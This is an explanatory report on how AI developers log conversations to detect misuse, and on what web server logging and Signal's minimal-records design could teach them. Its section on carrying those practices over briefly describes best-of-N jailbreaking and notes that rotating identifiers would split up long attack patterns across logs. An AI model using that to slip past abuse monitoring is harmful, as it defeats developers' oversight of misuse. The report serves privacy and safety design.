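# Logging AI conversations to detect misuse: what web server logs and minimal-logging messengers can teach

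## What conversation logs are and why two older practices are offered as models

A conversation log is the stored record of what a person typed to an AI model and what the model replied, along with the data attached to the exchange. Companies that run AI models over the internet, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, keep these logs for several reasons. One is abuse monitoring, which means examining how people use the service to find and stop violations of its rules, such as fraud, hacking or work on weapons.

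A conversation log contains two kinds of data, content and metadata. Content is the words, files and images in a prompt or reply, such as a pasted contract and the question "can my landlord do this?" Metadata is other data about the exchange, such as the account that sent the question, the time, the network address and the length.

Conversations with chatbots are often sensitive, because people share medical results, their employers' source code and letters they never send. Once a company has stored a conversation, an employee might read it, a thief might steal it or a court might demand it. The obvious remedy is to store less, and two older practices can serve as models. Web servers have long logged requests without logging what visitors send in them, and private messengers such as Signal keep hardly any records.

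### The path of one message

Suppose that an IT worker receives a suspicious email, uploads the attachment to a chatbot and asks what the program inside it would do.

The first records are created when the request arrives. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in May 2026, lists the user's network address, the browser type and settings, and the date and time of the request among the data the company collects automatically. If the worker reaches the model through an employer's own software, the request may pass through another company first. Cloudflare, for instance, sells a gateway that forwards requests to AI models. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, the gateway keeps logs by default, and these can include the full prompt and reply. A company other than the AI developer may therefore hold the first stored copy of a message.

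Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and others for business customers, describes them as stateless, meaning that no prompt or reply stays in the model. However, OpenAI's guide for developers describes a prompt cache, which keeps encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours so that the same text doesn't have to be processed twice. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator also receives data and keeps it under its own rules.

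The software around the model writes everything that lasts longer, even when no developer's server is involved. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested LM Studio and Ollama, two applications that run AI models on a user's own computer. The researchers submitted prompts tagged with unique codes, then searched the applications' files for the codes and found prompts from earlier sessions. They attributed the copies to logging by the application, not to anything that running a model requires. When they switched off the relevant setting and restarted, the same search found no codes. Keeping a conversation log is therefore a design decision, and it is technically possible for a developer to keep a smaller one.

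On a hosted service, the message also passes through a safety classifier, an automated system that scores prompts, replies or sets of exchanges for signs of misuse. A high score can produce a flagged conversation, one that a classifier or a report has marked for closer review. The IT worker's question could well be flagged, since a request to explain a malicious program looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. The score is also a trace, which OpenAI classes as metadata derived from customer content. That is accurate, but the line between metadata and content can be thin, because an entry reading "malware, high" contains none of the worker's words and still reveals roughly what they were about.

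By now the message may be stored in several places. The chat history keeps it so the worker can return to it, and the uploaded file may be stored separately in the user's file library. On OpenAI's API, the channel through which other companies' software calls its models, an abuse-monitoring log may contain the prompt, the reply and the classifier's output. A billing record lists the amount of text processed and the charge. Billing data is hard to switch off. When customers pay for models through Cloudflare's gateway, Cloudflare logs the billing details of their requests even if they have turned logging off.

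Then the worker deletes the chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the chat disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The separately saved file stays until the worker deletes it too, and for business workspaces, backups may keep a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. The deletion does not apply if OpenAI had already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account. OpenAI also keeps a record of the deletion request to prove that it complied.

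A retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it, and a single message can have several. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a deleted chat leaves the company's storage within 30 days, but if Anthropic's systems flagged the chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If the worker had clicked the thumbs-up button, Anthropic would keep the data tied to that feedback for five years. Deleting a chat also cannot remove it from a model that has already trained on it.

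This is not unique to one company. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, reviewed the leading developers' policies and found that all the major ones reserve broad security exceptions that override deletion. Deleting a conversation reliably removes it from the chat history, but whether the other copies are also deleted depends on why the company made them.

### Why developers store conversations

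| Trace | What it holds | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Content | Showing users their past chats |
| Training copy | Content, usually without the user's name | Improving models |
| Billing record | Metadata | Charging customers and keeping accounts |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Content, metadata and classifier scores | Detecting misuse |
| Backup | Whatever the original held | Recovering from failures |

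This report concerns conversations stored to detect misuse. This needs to be distinguished from storage for other purposes because a control that limits one kind of storage often doesn't affect another. A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of the user's chat history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A business can arrange for OpenAI to leave its content out of abuse-monitoring logs, but that content may still be stored because some features, such as saved conversation threads, cannot work without it.

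The purposes of storing conversations also overlap, which affects how much privacy a change in abuse monitoring could add. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of prompts and replies for its Covered Models, which are models whose capabilities bring extra rules. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, because the company already stored their conversations. If someone has two years of saved chats, dropping the abuse-monitoring copy would remove one group of potential readers, but the chats would still be stored. Whether to store conversations for abuse monitoring matters most for customers who had arranged for no record to be kept.

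That arrangement is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and replies after processing them, with stated exceptions. A hospital might use it so that a model can process patient notes without the notes staying on the developer's servers. The "zero" applies to content, and OpenAI puts account details, usage statistics and billing information in a separate category called system data. OpenAI's exceptions include images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company retains for manual review even under ZDR. It also reserves the right to withdraw particular models from a customer's ZDR arrangement after written notice.

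Some logs are a compromise between a full record and none, because they conceal who wrote each entry. A pseudonym is a code that stands for a user and lets an analyst link that user's records without learning the user's identity. For example, an analyst might see that "user 7f3a" asked about one company's login page on Monday and about forging its invoices on Thursday. Anyone who holds the table that matches codes to accounts can still identify the user, and the text itself may reveal who the user is even without the table.

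### The two proposed models

A web server's access log has one line per request. Apache's *Log Files*, the manual for a widely used server program, describes the standard fields, which record who made the request, when, what they asked for and the result. The standard formats have no field for the body of the request, the part that carries a submitted form, an uploaded file or a prompt to an AI model.

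A private messenger uses end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation can read the messages, and its operator keeps very little other data. Signal (2026), which aims to have access to "as close to no data as possible", published a grand jury subpoena for only the creation and last connection times of a list of accounts.

Engineers have already applied both practices to AI. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, covers calls to AI models. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default. Tools can still record details such as the model's name and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). Cloudflare offers a similar setting that drops the prompt and reply but keeps the token count, status, cost and duration. Moxie Marlinspike, the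 founder of the messenger Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* reports that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device generates and stores.

These examples don't show that a company can catch misuse of an AI service without logging what people write. OpenTelemetry's records help engineers find slow or failing software, and its stated reasons for leaving content out are storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. The standard is good evidence that a company can run the service day to day without logging that content.

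### Three tests for carrying the older practices over

Anthropic has argued that, for its most capable models, a developer can't find misuse if it keeps as little data as a web server or Signal does, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Examples include best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through, and a state-sponsored espionage campaign spread over many separate exchanges. Anthropic gives no count of the attacks that its stored data has exposed, so its argument rests on how the attacks work rather than on measured results. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement, Anthropic proposes to keep the detection but move the stored data into cloud infrastructure that the customer controls.

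Whether an older practice carries over depends on three things, and the answers can differ from one part of a log to the next.

When someone tries thousands of passwords on a website, the access log can reveal the attack without recording the passwords, because it shows a burst of requests to the login page from one address. Misuse of an AI model is more often found in the text of the conversation. An IT worker asking about a malicious attachment and a criminal asking how to improve it could send prompts of the same length, at the same hour, at the same cost. Metadata would still provide some evidence. Several hundred prompts of nearly equal length within an hour might indicate best-of-N jailbreaking, though a company running automated tests on its own product would leave a similar trail.

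Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, surveyed 14 online services in 2021 about twelve kinds of abuse and summarised the results in Brookings' *Why encryption and online safety go hand-in-hand*. She separated "content-dependent" detection methods, which require that the provider can look at users' files and messages at will, from "content-oblivious" ones, which do not. User reports are content-oblivious, and the providers rated them the most useful method for nine of the twelve kinds, all except spam, child sexual abuse imagery and other sexual exploitation of children. This is the best argument for the messenger model, since a service that cannot read messages can still act when a recipient complains. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and its result depends on messages having a recipient. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a scam email has no reason to report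 the conversation, and the person who receives the email never saw the conversation.

A messenger can deliver an encrypted message without reading it, but an AI model has to process a user's words to answer them, so some machine must handle them in readable form. How much this exposes the user depends on whose machine it is and who else can see the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article from about September 2026, distinguishes a promise that a company's employees cannot see the data from a promise that its systems cannot, and points out that any software that scans a conversation must first decrypt it.

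However, a provider can review conversations without storing them. Microsoft's automated review of prompts and replies works this way, and the company stores copies for human reviewers. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified abuse monitoring can opt out of both the storage and the human review, though the automated review may continue. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to agree to human review.

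## What web server logs record, and how operators strip and expire them

An ordinary web server access log contains a good deal of information about individual visitors, even though it omits the body of each request. Operators can obscure the personal details and delete the log on a schedule.

### One line of an access log

Suppose that a tenant signs in to a housing charity's website and searches for advice. The server might add this line to its log:

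```
203.0.113.77 - mpatel [14/Sep/2026:09:12:41 +0000] "GET /search?q=landlord+changed+locks HTTP/1.1" 200 5120 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) Firefox/142.0"
```

This is the Combined Log Format. The Common Log Format has the same fields but ends after the number 5120. Early versions of Apache kept the last two fields in separate files, according to *Access logs*, a page of University of Cambridge course notes. Apache defines the fields as follows.

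| Part of the line | Field | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.77 | Client address | The IP address that sent the request |
| - | Remote identity | A name supplied by the visitor's own computer; the hyphen means there is none, and Apache calls the field highly unreliable |
| mpatel | Login name | The account name, if the server itself checked a password |
| 14/Sep/2026:09:12:41 +0000 | Time | When the server received the request, to the second, with the time zone |
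| GET /search?q=landlord+changed+locks HTTP/1.1 | Request line | The method, the address within the site and the version of the protocol |
| 200 | Status code | The result: codes starting with 2 mean success, 3 a redirection, 4 an error by the visitor's software and 5 an error by the server |
| 5120 | Size | The number of bytes in the reply, without its headers |
| "-" | Referer (a misspelling that became standard) | The page that led the visitor here, if the browser reports one |
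| Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0) Firefox/142.0 | User agent | The browser's description of itself |

The login name identifies a person directly, but if a site has its own sign-in page, that field usually contains only a hyphen. The IP address identifies a person less reliably, because it may belong to a proxy, which forwards requests for many people. Even so, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University treats the address as sensitive. Its examples of bad code include a program that logs a visitor's IP address after a security error, since someone could use the entries to build a profile of the visitor's browsing. Université Toulouse Capitole (2023) also accepts in its log policy that entries may count as personal data, because parts of them can be traced back to the user.

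### Why the body stays out, and how content gets in anyway

The tenant's search terms appear in the example because the site put them in the web address. If the site had sent them as a submitted form, the request line would have been "POST /search HTTP/1.1", and the log would contain nothing about a landlord or locks.

One reason to leave bodies out is their size. Apache estimates that an access log grows by a megabyte or more for every 10,000 requests, or about 100 bytes per request. Logging one three-megabyte photo would take as much space as 30,000 ordinary lines.

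Request and response bodies also carry passwords, card numbers and medical details, and more people can often read a log than the database it describes. The UK Home Office warns its engineers that people with access to log storage may not be legally allowed to see personal information that ends up there. It advises engineers to log selected fields instead of whole requests and responses.

The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, also warns in its recommendation on logging, *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), that data copied from the main system into a log can remain there after the original's deletion date. It therefore recommends that a log entry identify the record someone opened or changed without repeating its contents. This is usually enough for running a website. An engineer who sees a status code of 500 knows that a page is failing and can reproduce the fault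 with invented data.

Content still gets into web logs, most commonly when a site puts a visitor's words in the address, as in the example. The browser may then send the search page's full address in the Referer field to the next site the visitor opens, and that site's server logs it.

Error logs can also record what users submit. When a script on the server writes an error message, Apache copies it into the error log. If the script prints the form it failed to process, the log will contain the whole form. Apache also has a setting that records everything such scripts receive and return, but according to its manual, this setting is only for testing and not for live servers.

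An operator can keep query strings out of the log without losing the rest of the line. Apache's log format lets the operator record the parts of the request line separately, so the server can log "/search" and drop everything after the question mark. Error messages are harder to control because their wording depends on whoever wrote the software.

The convention of omitting bodies from logs also has exceptions. The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, asks developers to record "when, where, who and what" for each security event. It lists the request body as an optional detail and suggests a separate file or table for it. Entries can contain full content, though OWASP expects most to contain an extract or a summary. OWASP advises that developers should usually remove, mask, hash or encrypt passwords, access tokens, health data and card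 details rather than log them directly.

OWASP is describing logs that an application writes about itself, which can be much more detailed than the server's access log. An AI developer's conversation log is this kind of application log, so the relevant web practice is to record content only for a stated purpose and keep it separate from routine entries.

### Making a visitor traceable

Some guidance on web logs, however, asks operators to record more. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, did so in *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*, also known as RFC 6302 (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011).

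The reason was that the global pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses, the older and shorter type, had run out that February, and internet providers would have to share one address among several customers. Previously, a provider could find a customer from the address in a server's log. With sharing, that address could match hundreds of households.

Durand and colleagues therefore recommended that servers also log the source port, a number that distinguishes one connection from another at the same address, and a time accurate to the second. The provider can compare these with its own records to find which customer was using that port at that time. They said the purpose was to identify customers after an abuse complaint or a public safety request from the authorities. They set no retention period, which they considered out of scope.

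Two years later the IETF published RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a privacy guide for protocol designers. In it, Cooper (2013) cited RFC 6302 as an example of a recommendation to store data about the people who start communications. Cooper warned that anyone who stores such data may lose control of it, and that designers must weigh this risk against the benefits.

Many operators never adopted the 2011 advice. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, an IETF draft rather than an adopted standard, reports that servers do not routinely log the source port, which makes it increasingly difficult for police to identify suspects. Neither of the two standard log formats has a field for the port.

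If an operator blocks a shared address after an attack, innocent people who use it also lose access, which Cooper lists as a form of misattribution. AI developers need the address less, because most of their users sign in or send a key that identifies the customer. That makes misuse easier to attribute, but it also means that blurring the address alone would do little for the user's privacy.

### Three ways to weaken an address

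Operators who want statistics or security alerts without keeping a full list of visitors can alter the address before storing it. The table shows how the tenant's address might look on two consecutive days under each method. The codes are made up and shortened.

| Treatment | Monday | Tuesday | What a reader of the log can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203.0.113.77 | 203.0.113.77 | The full address |
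| Cut the last number | 203.0.113.0 | 203.0.113.0 | A group of 256 possible addresses |
| Plain hash | 9c41e7 | 9c41e7 | The full address, after some computation |
| Hash with a secret salt, replaced daily | 5fa6c9 | d20b83 | Which requests came from one address on one day |

An IPv4 address consists of four numbers from 0 to 255, so replacing the last with zero leaves 256 addresses that could be the tenant's. The tenant is hidden only among the people an observer cannot tell apart, whom Cooper calls the anonymity set. Cooper notes that this set depends on what the observer already knows. Only a few of the 256 addresses may have been active at 9:12, and perhaps only one of those visitors used that version of Firefox. If a single employer owns all 256 addresses, the shortened address still identifies the employer.

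A plain hash of an IPv4 address is a pseudonym that almost anyone can undo. A hash function turns any input into a code of fixed length, and nobody can practically run a good one backwards to recover the input. But IPv4 has only 2<sup>32</sup> addresses, or about 4.3 billion, so an attacker can hash every one, store the results and look up each code from the log. At a million hashes per second, a slow rate for a modern computer, this takes about 72 minutes.

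A salt is a random value that the operator mixes into each address before hashing it. If the salt is long and secret, an attacker who steals only the log cannot build the lookup table, because computing the hashes requires the salt. If the operator stores the salt next to the log, an attacker can steal both and build the table.

If the operator also replaces the salt every day, the same address produces one code on Monday and an unrelated code on Tuesday, so the codes no longer link the two days' visits. An operator who destroys Monday's salt can no longer recompute Monday's codes. Replacing the salt daily follows Cooper's principle in RFC 6973 that pseudonyms protect people better when each one covers fewer actions and is replaced often.

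Changing the salt daily makes some attacks harder to see. Someone who tries 2,000 passwords in an hour still appears as a single code with many requests, but someone who tries 50 a day for two weeks appears as 14 unrelated visitors, none of them very suspicious. A weekly salt would expose more of that pattern, but it would also expose more of every other visitor's habits.

All three treatments also leave the rest of the line untouched. In the tenant's case, the log would still contain the name "mpatel".

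### Rotation and retention periods

Web server logs grow continuously and would eventually fill the disk. Operators manage this with log rotation, in which a program closes the current file at a set time or size and starts a new one. Apache includes a tool for this, with 24 hours and 100 megabytes as example settings. Most versions of Linux include a similar program, logrotate, that can also compress old files and delete them on a schedule.

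Rotation doesn't delete anything by itself. A server that starts a new file every midnight keeps every entry indefinitely unless the operator limits the number of files. If the limit is 14 daily files, the program removes the oldest each night, and no entry lasts much longer than two weeks. This method is reliable partly because all the lines in a file expire together, so nobody has to search for particular people or decide which lines matter.

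Copies of log entries can remain after the originals are deleted on schedule. OWASP applies the retention period to temporary debugging logs, backups and extracts as well as to the main log. It also says operators should not destroy entries before the period ends or keep them after it. Early deletion can remove evidence of a break-in before anyone has noticed it.

The CNIL recommends keeping logs for six months to one year. Its 2021 recommendation describes this as a balance between having enough data to identify attacks and holding so much that the log becomes a target or may be used for other purposes. Longer periods need a specific justification, and the CNIL suggests that up to three years can be reasonable where an organisation uses the log to check that staff aren't abusing sensitive data. The CNIL (2024) repeated the six-to-twelve-month range in its security guide and told organisations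 never to keep logs without a time limit.

The 2021 recommendation covers records of what authorised users do inside an application and expressly excludes logs from equipment at the edge of a network, so it is not a rule for every public website. The CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d'un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) covers a system that does handle web addresses, the proxies that employers use to block harmful websites. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq gives its retention period as the same six months to one year.

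Six months is much longer than the 30 days for which OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for safety purposes. But the CNIL's range assumes a log with little content in it, so the difference does not show that AI developers are stricter than the regulator asks. If an organisation deletes the main data in less than six months, the CNIL recommends keeping that data out of the log and using pseudonyms or identifiers that are hard to trace back. If that is impossible, software should purge the data from the log when its original retention period ends. For an AI service, this would mean that a long-lived security log could record that a chat took place but should not keep the chat's text after its deletion date.

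An operator can also restrict the use of a log before deleting it. Université Toulouse Capitole keeps its logs for at most one year, but after three months it allows their use only on an official request or in anonymous form. To do this, it keeps logs less than three months old in a separate store. Staff can investigate recent incidents as usual, and a court or the police could still obtain older logs until they are deleted.

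### When the request is the content: the AOL release

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries that some 657,000 Americans had entered over three months. A team at the company hoped the data would help academic researchers. AOL had replaced each user's screen name with a numeric pseudonym that stayed the same across all of that user's queries.

*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006), a New York Times report, showed that a user identified only by a number could be traced through her searches. User 4417749 had made hundreds of searches, including one for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", several for people with the surname Arnold, and one for homes sold in a particular housing development in the same county. The reporters followed these clues to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She confirmed that the searches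 were hers after a reporter read them to her.

The reporters could identify her only by combining several queries, which the constant number let them do. Thousands of people match the town and many more match the surname, but few match both. If the number had changed each day, the reporters could have linked only the queries she typed on the same day. That would have made her harder to find, but it would not have protected someone who searched for their own name and their illness in a single session.

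The text could also mislead. Arnold's searches included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", and a stranger might have concluded that she was seriously ill. She told Barbaro and Zeller that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. An analyst looking for misuse can make the same mistake, since they can't tell from a worrying query alone why someone typed it.

AOL's ordinary retention period did not protect users either. A company spokesman said AOL kept each user's search history for one month. The published data came from a separate system for internal researchers, which held three months of queries without screen names. AOL took the file down and apologised, but copies were already circulating online.

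A search engine's request line contains the user's query, so the usual separation between a harmless log and a sensitive request body never protected AOL's users. Prompts to an AI model are often longer than search queries and contain more context, so a list of prompts that kept the same pseudonym for each user would probably expose people more easily.

### What the convention would miss in an AI service

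Access logs work well for detecting attacks that change the pattern of requests. In a flood, one IP address or a group of them sends far more requests than any person could. In a scan, an attacker tries hundreds of URLs on a site in search of a forgotten administration page, and the log fills with status code 404, "not found". Operators can detect both without reading the body of any request. OWASP's *Security Logging and Monitoring Failures* (2021) counts it as a monitoring failure when scans by security-testing tools trigger no alert.

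An AI prompt, by contrast, normally travels in the body. If the IT worker with the suspicious attachment and a criminal trying to improve the same program each sent a prompt, the Common Log Format might record the two requests like this:

```
198.51.100.20 - - [14/Sep/2026:10:03:17 +0000] "POST /v1/chat HTTP/1.1" 200 6144
203.0.113.45 - - [14/Sep/2026:10:03:49 +0000] "POST /v1/chat HTTP/1.1" 200 6098
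```

Nothing in either line concerns malware. The status code doesn't help, because a server that delivers the model's refusal would normally return 200 as well. The last number is the size of the reply. An Apache add-on module also counts the bytes received, which would at least separate long prompts from short ones. An AI developer that followed the web convention literally could catch someone overloading its service or guessing passwords, but would discard most of the evidence of what people were using the model to do.

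Web security has a similar problem because attackers can hide harmful commands in a submitted form. OWASP recommends that the application check the input and log failed checks. Each log entry can include the event type, severity and confidence level, with or without the input itself. A safety classifier can produce the same kind of entry for a prompt.

According to Mondaq, the CNIL's 2026 recommendation on filtering proxies relaxes its limits on content when the system detects a malicious payload. This is a precedent for making an exception for content after a warning, but such an exception only works if the first check is good enough. If a classifier misses a dangerous prompt and the developer has kept nothing else, nobody can review it later.

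AI developers who must examine some content can still use several practices from web logging, of which fixed fields are the easiest to adopt. If engineers decide in advance what a log entry may contain, nobody can put a medical letter in a routine log by saving the whole request. Standard terms also make alerts simpler to write, which is the purpose of OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet*.

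Automatic expiry also works for AI conversation logs. However, rotation deletes all the entries in a file together, and a developer may want to keep a flagged conversation longer for an investigation. The simplest solution is to copy that conversation into a separate store with its own deletion date and let the original file expire on time. Keeping the whole file longer would also keep thousands of unrelated conversations.

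Short-lived identifiers need more adjustment. If each user's identifier changed daily, the developer could still detect best-of-N jailbreaking if the attacker sent all the variations in one afternoon. But the records of a month-long espionage campaign, the kind of misuse Anthropic gives as a reason for storing data, would be split across many identifiers. The developer therefore has to decide how long a pattern it needs to see and keep each identifier for about that long. The identifier must also replace the account name and any customer key, because hiding only the IP address would leave the user identified.

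OWASP advises organisations to keep security logs separate from other logs, restrict who can read them and record every access. An AI developer could follow this advice by keeping abuse-monitoring records away from staff who train models or study how customers use the product. AOL's research system contained no screen names, but it held more of Arnold's searches than the system that contained them, and a research team was able to publish those searches.

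## What minimal-logging messengers keep, and how they handle abuse

Signal can give investigators only an account's creation time and the date it last connected to Signal's servers. Legal papers from 2016 to 2026 support this. They are stronger evidence than a privacy policy, because a company that conceals records from a court risks punishment.

### What Signal has handed over

The first demand for user data that Signal made public came in the first half of 2016, when federal prosecutors in Virginia sent a grand jury subpoena, an order to produce evidence for a jury that decides whether to bring criminal charges. The prosecutors wanted names, postal and email addresses, payment methods, IP address logs, call records and any other accounts linked through browser cookies for two phone numbers. *Open Whisper Documents* (2016), from the American Civil Liberties Union lawyers who represented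 Signal's developer, includes the full request.

One phone number had no Signal account. For the other, Signal supplied the time the account was created and the date it last connected. Signal (2016) explained that it did not store a user's contacts, even as hashes, or any record of whom the user had communicated with.

The lawyers also objected that US law requires a court order or search warrant for some of these items. The objection made no practical difference because Signal had none of them, but it could matter a great deal to a company that stores more. Lawyers interviewed for The Intercept's *Subpoena to Encrypted App Provider Highlights Overbroad FBI Requests for Information* (2016) thought the FBI was probably still asking companies for more than the law allows.

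Signal's *Government Requests* page lists eight disclosures up to November 2026. The table shows five of them.

| Demand | What investigators asked for | What Signal produced |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, Virginia, 2016 | Names, addresses, payment methods, IP address logs and more for two phone numbers | Creation time and last connection date for one account |
| Subpoena, California, disclosed April 2021 | Users' names, addresses and correspondence | Creation time and last connection date for each account |
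| Warrant, Santa Clara County, disclosed October 2021 | Name, address, messages, call records and every login | Creation time and last connection date |
| Subpoena, District of Columbia, disclosed March 2026 | Creation and last connection times for 37 phone numbers | Data for six accounts |
| Subpoena, District of Columbia, October 2026 | All account information for four phone numbers | Creation time and last connection date for one account |

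After the April 2021 subpoena, Signal (2021) said it had provided the same information as in 2016. The Santa Clara warrant is more revealing because the police asked directly for a connection log. According to ZDNet, they wanted the IP address, date and time of each login, and the date and time of every connection to Signal. Signal (2021) again had only the two account records to give. A full connection log would suggest when someone sleeps and works, while the last connection date shows only that the app was in use that day.

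The subpoena for 37 phone numbers shows the same limit. By then prosecutors were asking only for the two things Signal keeps, but seven of the numbers had no account, and for another 24 Signal had nothing from the period in question. Although Signal did not explain those 24, keeping only the latest connection date would produce such results. Suppose someone registered in 2021 and has used Signal daily ever since. If prosecutors ask about March 2024, the creation time is too early and the last connection date is too late, so Signal has nothing to hand over.

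In October 2026 prosecutors in the same district asked Signal about four more numbers, three of which had no account. anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) reports that the prosecutors attached standard instructions written for banks, including a request for images of cheques. They also asked for the time of the last connection, which Signal could not give because it keeps only the date.

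Signal finds these records by phone number. In *Response to Order Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2703(d) & 3512*, Signal's lawyers Kaufman and Granick (2021) answered an order about an account that investigators knew only by its profile name. Signal cannot see profile names, so it could not match the name to any records.

Telegram keeps more data than Signal. Cox (2026), in *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like*, reported on a letter in which Telegram gave US investigators a user's data after a court order. According to *What Telegram hands US investigators, per a court letter* (2026), the data consisted of the user ID, the phone number, the name on the account, and the IP address and time of the last login. The login was on 8 October 2025 and Telegram dated its letter 4 September 2026, so it had kept the IP address for almost eleven months. An internet provider may be able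 to match that address and time to a customer, which it could not do with only the last connection date that Signal keeps.

Signal may have received more demands than it has published, because courts often forbid companies to reveal them. A judge extended the ban on discussing the 2021 Santa Clara warrant four times, and Signal (2024) published six orders that extended the delay for two later warrants.

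### How Signal works with so few records

End-to-end encryption prevents Signal from reading the content of the messages its server relays. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced computer-checked proofs that Signal's code for one-to-one chats protects messages even when an attacker controls the network and the servers. According to anoni.net, the proofs do not cover group chats or the servers. The legal responses remain better evidence of what the servers store.

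A server that cannot read messages could still record who sends them to whom. Signal's sealed sender feature hides the sender. jlund (2018), in *Technology preview*, a post on Signal's blog, compares it to posting a parcel with only the destination written on the outside. The sender's phone takes four steps:

1. It encrypts the message as usual.
2. It adds a sender certificate, a short-lived credential from Signal that contains the sender's phone number, public key and an expiry time.
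3. It encrypts the message and certificate together in an outer envelope that only the recipient can open.
4. It hands the envelope to the server without logging in, along with a delivery token that belongs to the recipient.

The recipient's phone opens the envelope and checks that the key in the certificate matches the one that sealed it, so nobody can pose as another user. The server needs only the recipient's identity to deliver the envelope. Signal might still be able to infer the sender from the IP address of the sender's phone and from timing, because two people who keep replying to each other within seconds create a recognisable pattern. jlund acknowledged that Signal was still working on protection against both methods.

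A messenger also has to show new users which of their friends already use it. Signal originally sent its server a hash of each phone number in the user's address book. In *Technology preview*, Moxie Marlinspike (writing as moxie0, 2017) pointed out that such hashes are almost always reversible. As with IPv4 addresses, there are few enough phone numbers for an attacker to hash them all. Signal did not keep the hashes, but users had to trust it on this, and a hacker could have changed the server's software to record them.

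In 2017 Signal therefore moved the lookup into an enclave, an isolated part of a server designed to keep its operator from seeing inside. The phone checks that the enclave is running the code Signal has published, then sends it the encrypted phone numbers. The enclave decrypts them, compares them with the list of registered users and returns the matches in encrypted form.

Even then, an operator could watch which parts of the memory the enclave reads and work out which numbers it has looked up. Signal first solved this by making the enclave read the whole list of users every time. *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022) describes a faster method, which moves each record to a new random position whenever the enclave reads it. In a simplified example with a billion users, one lookup takes about 1,800 memory accesses instead of a billion. CyberInsider reports that researchers found two flaws,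 since fixed, that could have let a malicious operator read the enclave's memory.

These techniques are only part of the reason Signal keeps so little data. Its servers could log the time and IP address of every connection despite the encryption, but Signal chooses not to. An AI developer could make the same choice without any new technology, but it would then be unable to see the bursts of requests that can reveal an automated attack.

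### Limiting abuse without reading messages

A service that cannot read messages can still discourage abuse by making accounts cost money. Signal's developers used phone numbers to limit spam because people usually have to pay for them (Shelton, *Signal introduces registration without a phone number*, 2026). In September 2026, Signal began testing registration without a number on Android for a one-time fee of about $3. The payment is not directly linked to the account, and Signal may raise the price if these accounts become a source of spam (AboutSignal, *Signal registration without a phone number now available in Android beta*, 2026).

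The fee discourages mass registration without creating a record of who registered. An AI developer could charge for accounts in the same way, but this would deter someone who needs thousands of accounts much more than someone who needs one.

Signal also limits how much a sender can send in a given time. The server used to apply these rate limits to the account that logged in, but senders don't log in when they use sealed sender. The delivery token partly solves this problem. It is a 96-bit code that the recipient's phone derives from a secret profile key and shares only with contacts and other people the recipient has approved. Strangers don't have the token, so they normally have to log in to send messages, and the rate limits still apply to them.

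If the user blocks someone who has the profile key, the key changes and the old token stops working. Users can choose to accept sealed messages from anyone, which increases the risk of abuse.

All of these controls affect who can reach whom and how often. The operator cannot tell from them whether an approved contact has sent a threat or a fraudulent investment offer, so it relies on recipients to report such messages.

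### Proving that a report is genuine

Anyone can type out a threat and report it as someone else's message. An ordinary platform can compare the report with its own copy of the message, but the operator of an encrypted messenger has no readable copy. In 2016 Facebook introduced message franking to solve this problem.

Facebook built it for Secret Conversations, an encrypted mode in its Messenger app. According to Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016), the keys to these conversations exist only on users' devices. A talk abstract in the Oxford Mathematical Institute's *Seminar series* describes the problem as Bob forging a report to incriminate Alice. Facebook addresses this with two HMACs. An HMAC is a short code calculated from some data and a secret key. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can produce the right code without the key.

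In simplified notation, the two codes are:

```
T = HMAC(k, m)
R = HMAC(K, T || x)
```

Here *m* is the message, *k* is a random key that Alice's phone makes for that message, and *K* is a secret key that only Facebook holds. The letter *x* stands for details such as the sender, the recipient and the time, and the two bars mean that the data on either side is joined together. The process works as follows:

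1. Alice's phone calculates *T*, which commits her to the message without revealing it. The phone encrypts *m* and *k* for Bob and sends the result to Facebook along with *T*.
2. Facebook calculates *R* from *T* and *x*, then forwards everything to Bob. It doesn't have to keep a copy.
3. Bob's phone decrypts the message, recalculates *T* from *m* and *k*, and rejects the message if the result doesn't match.
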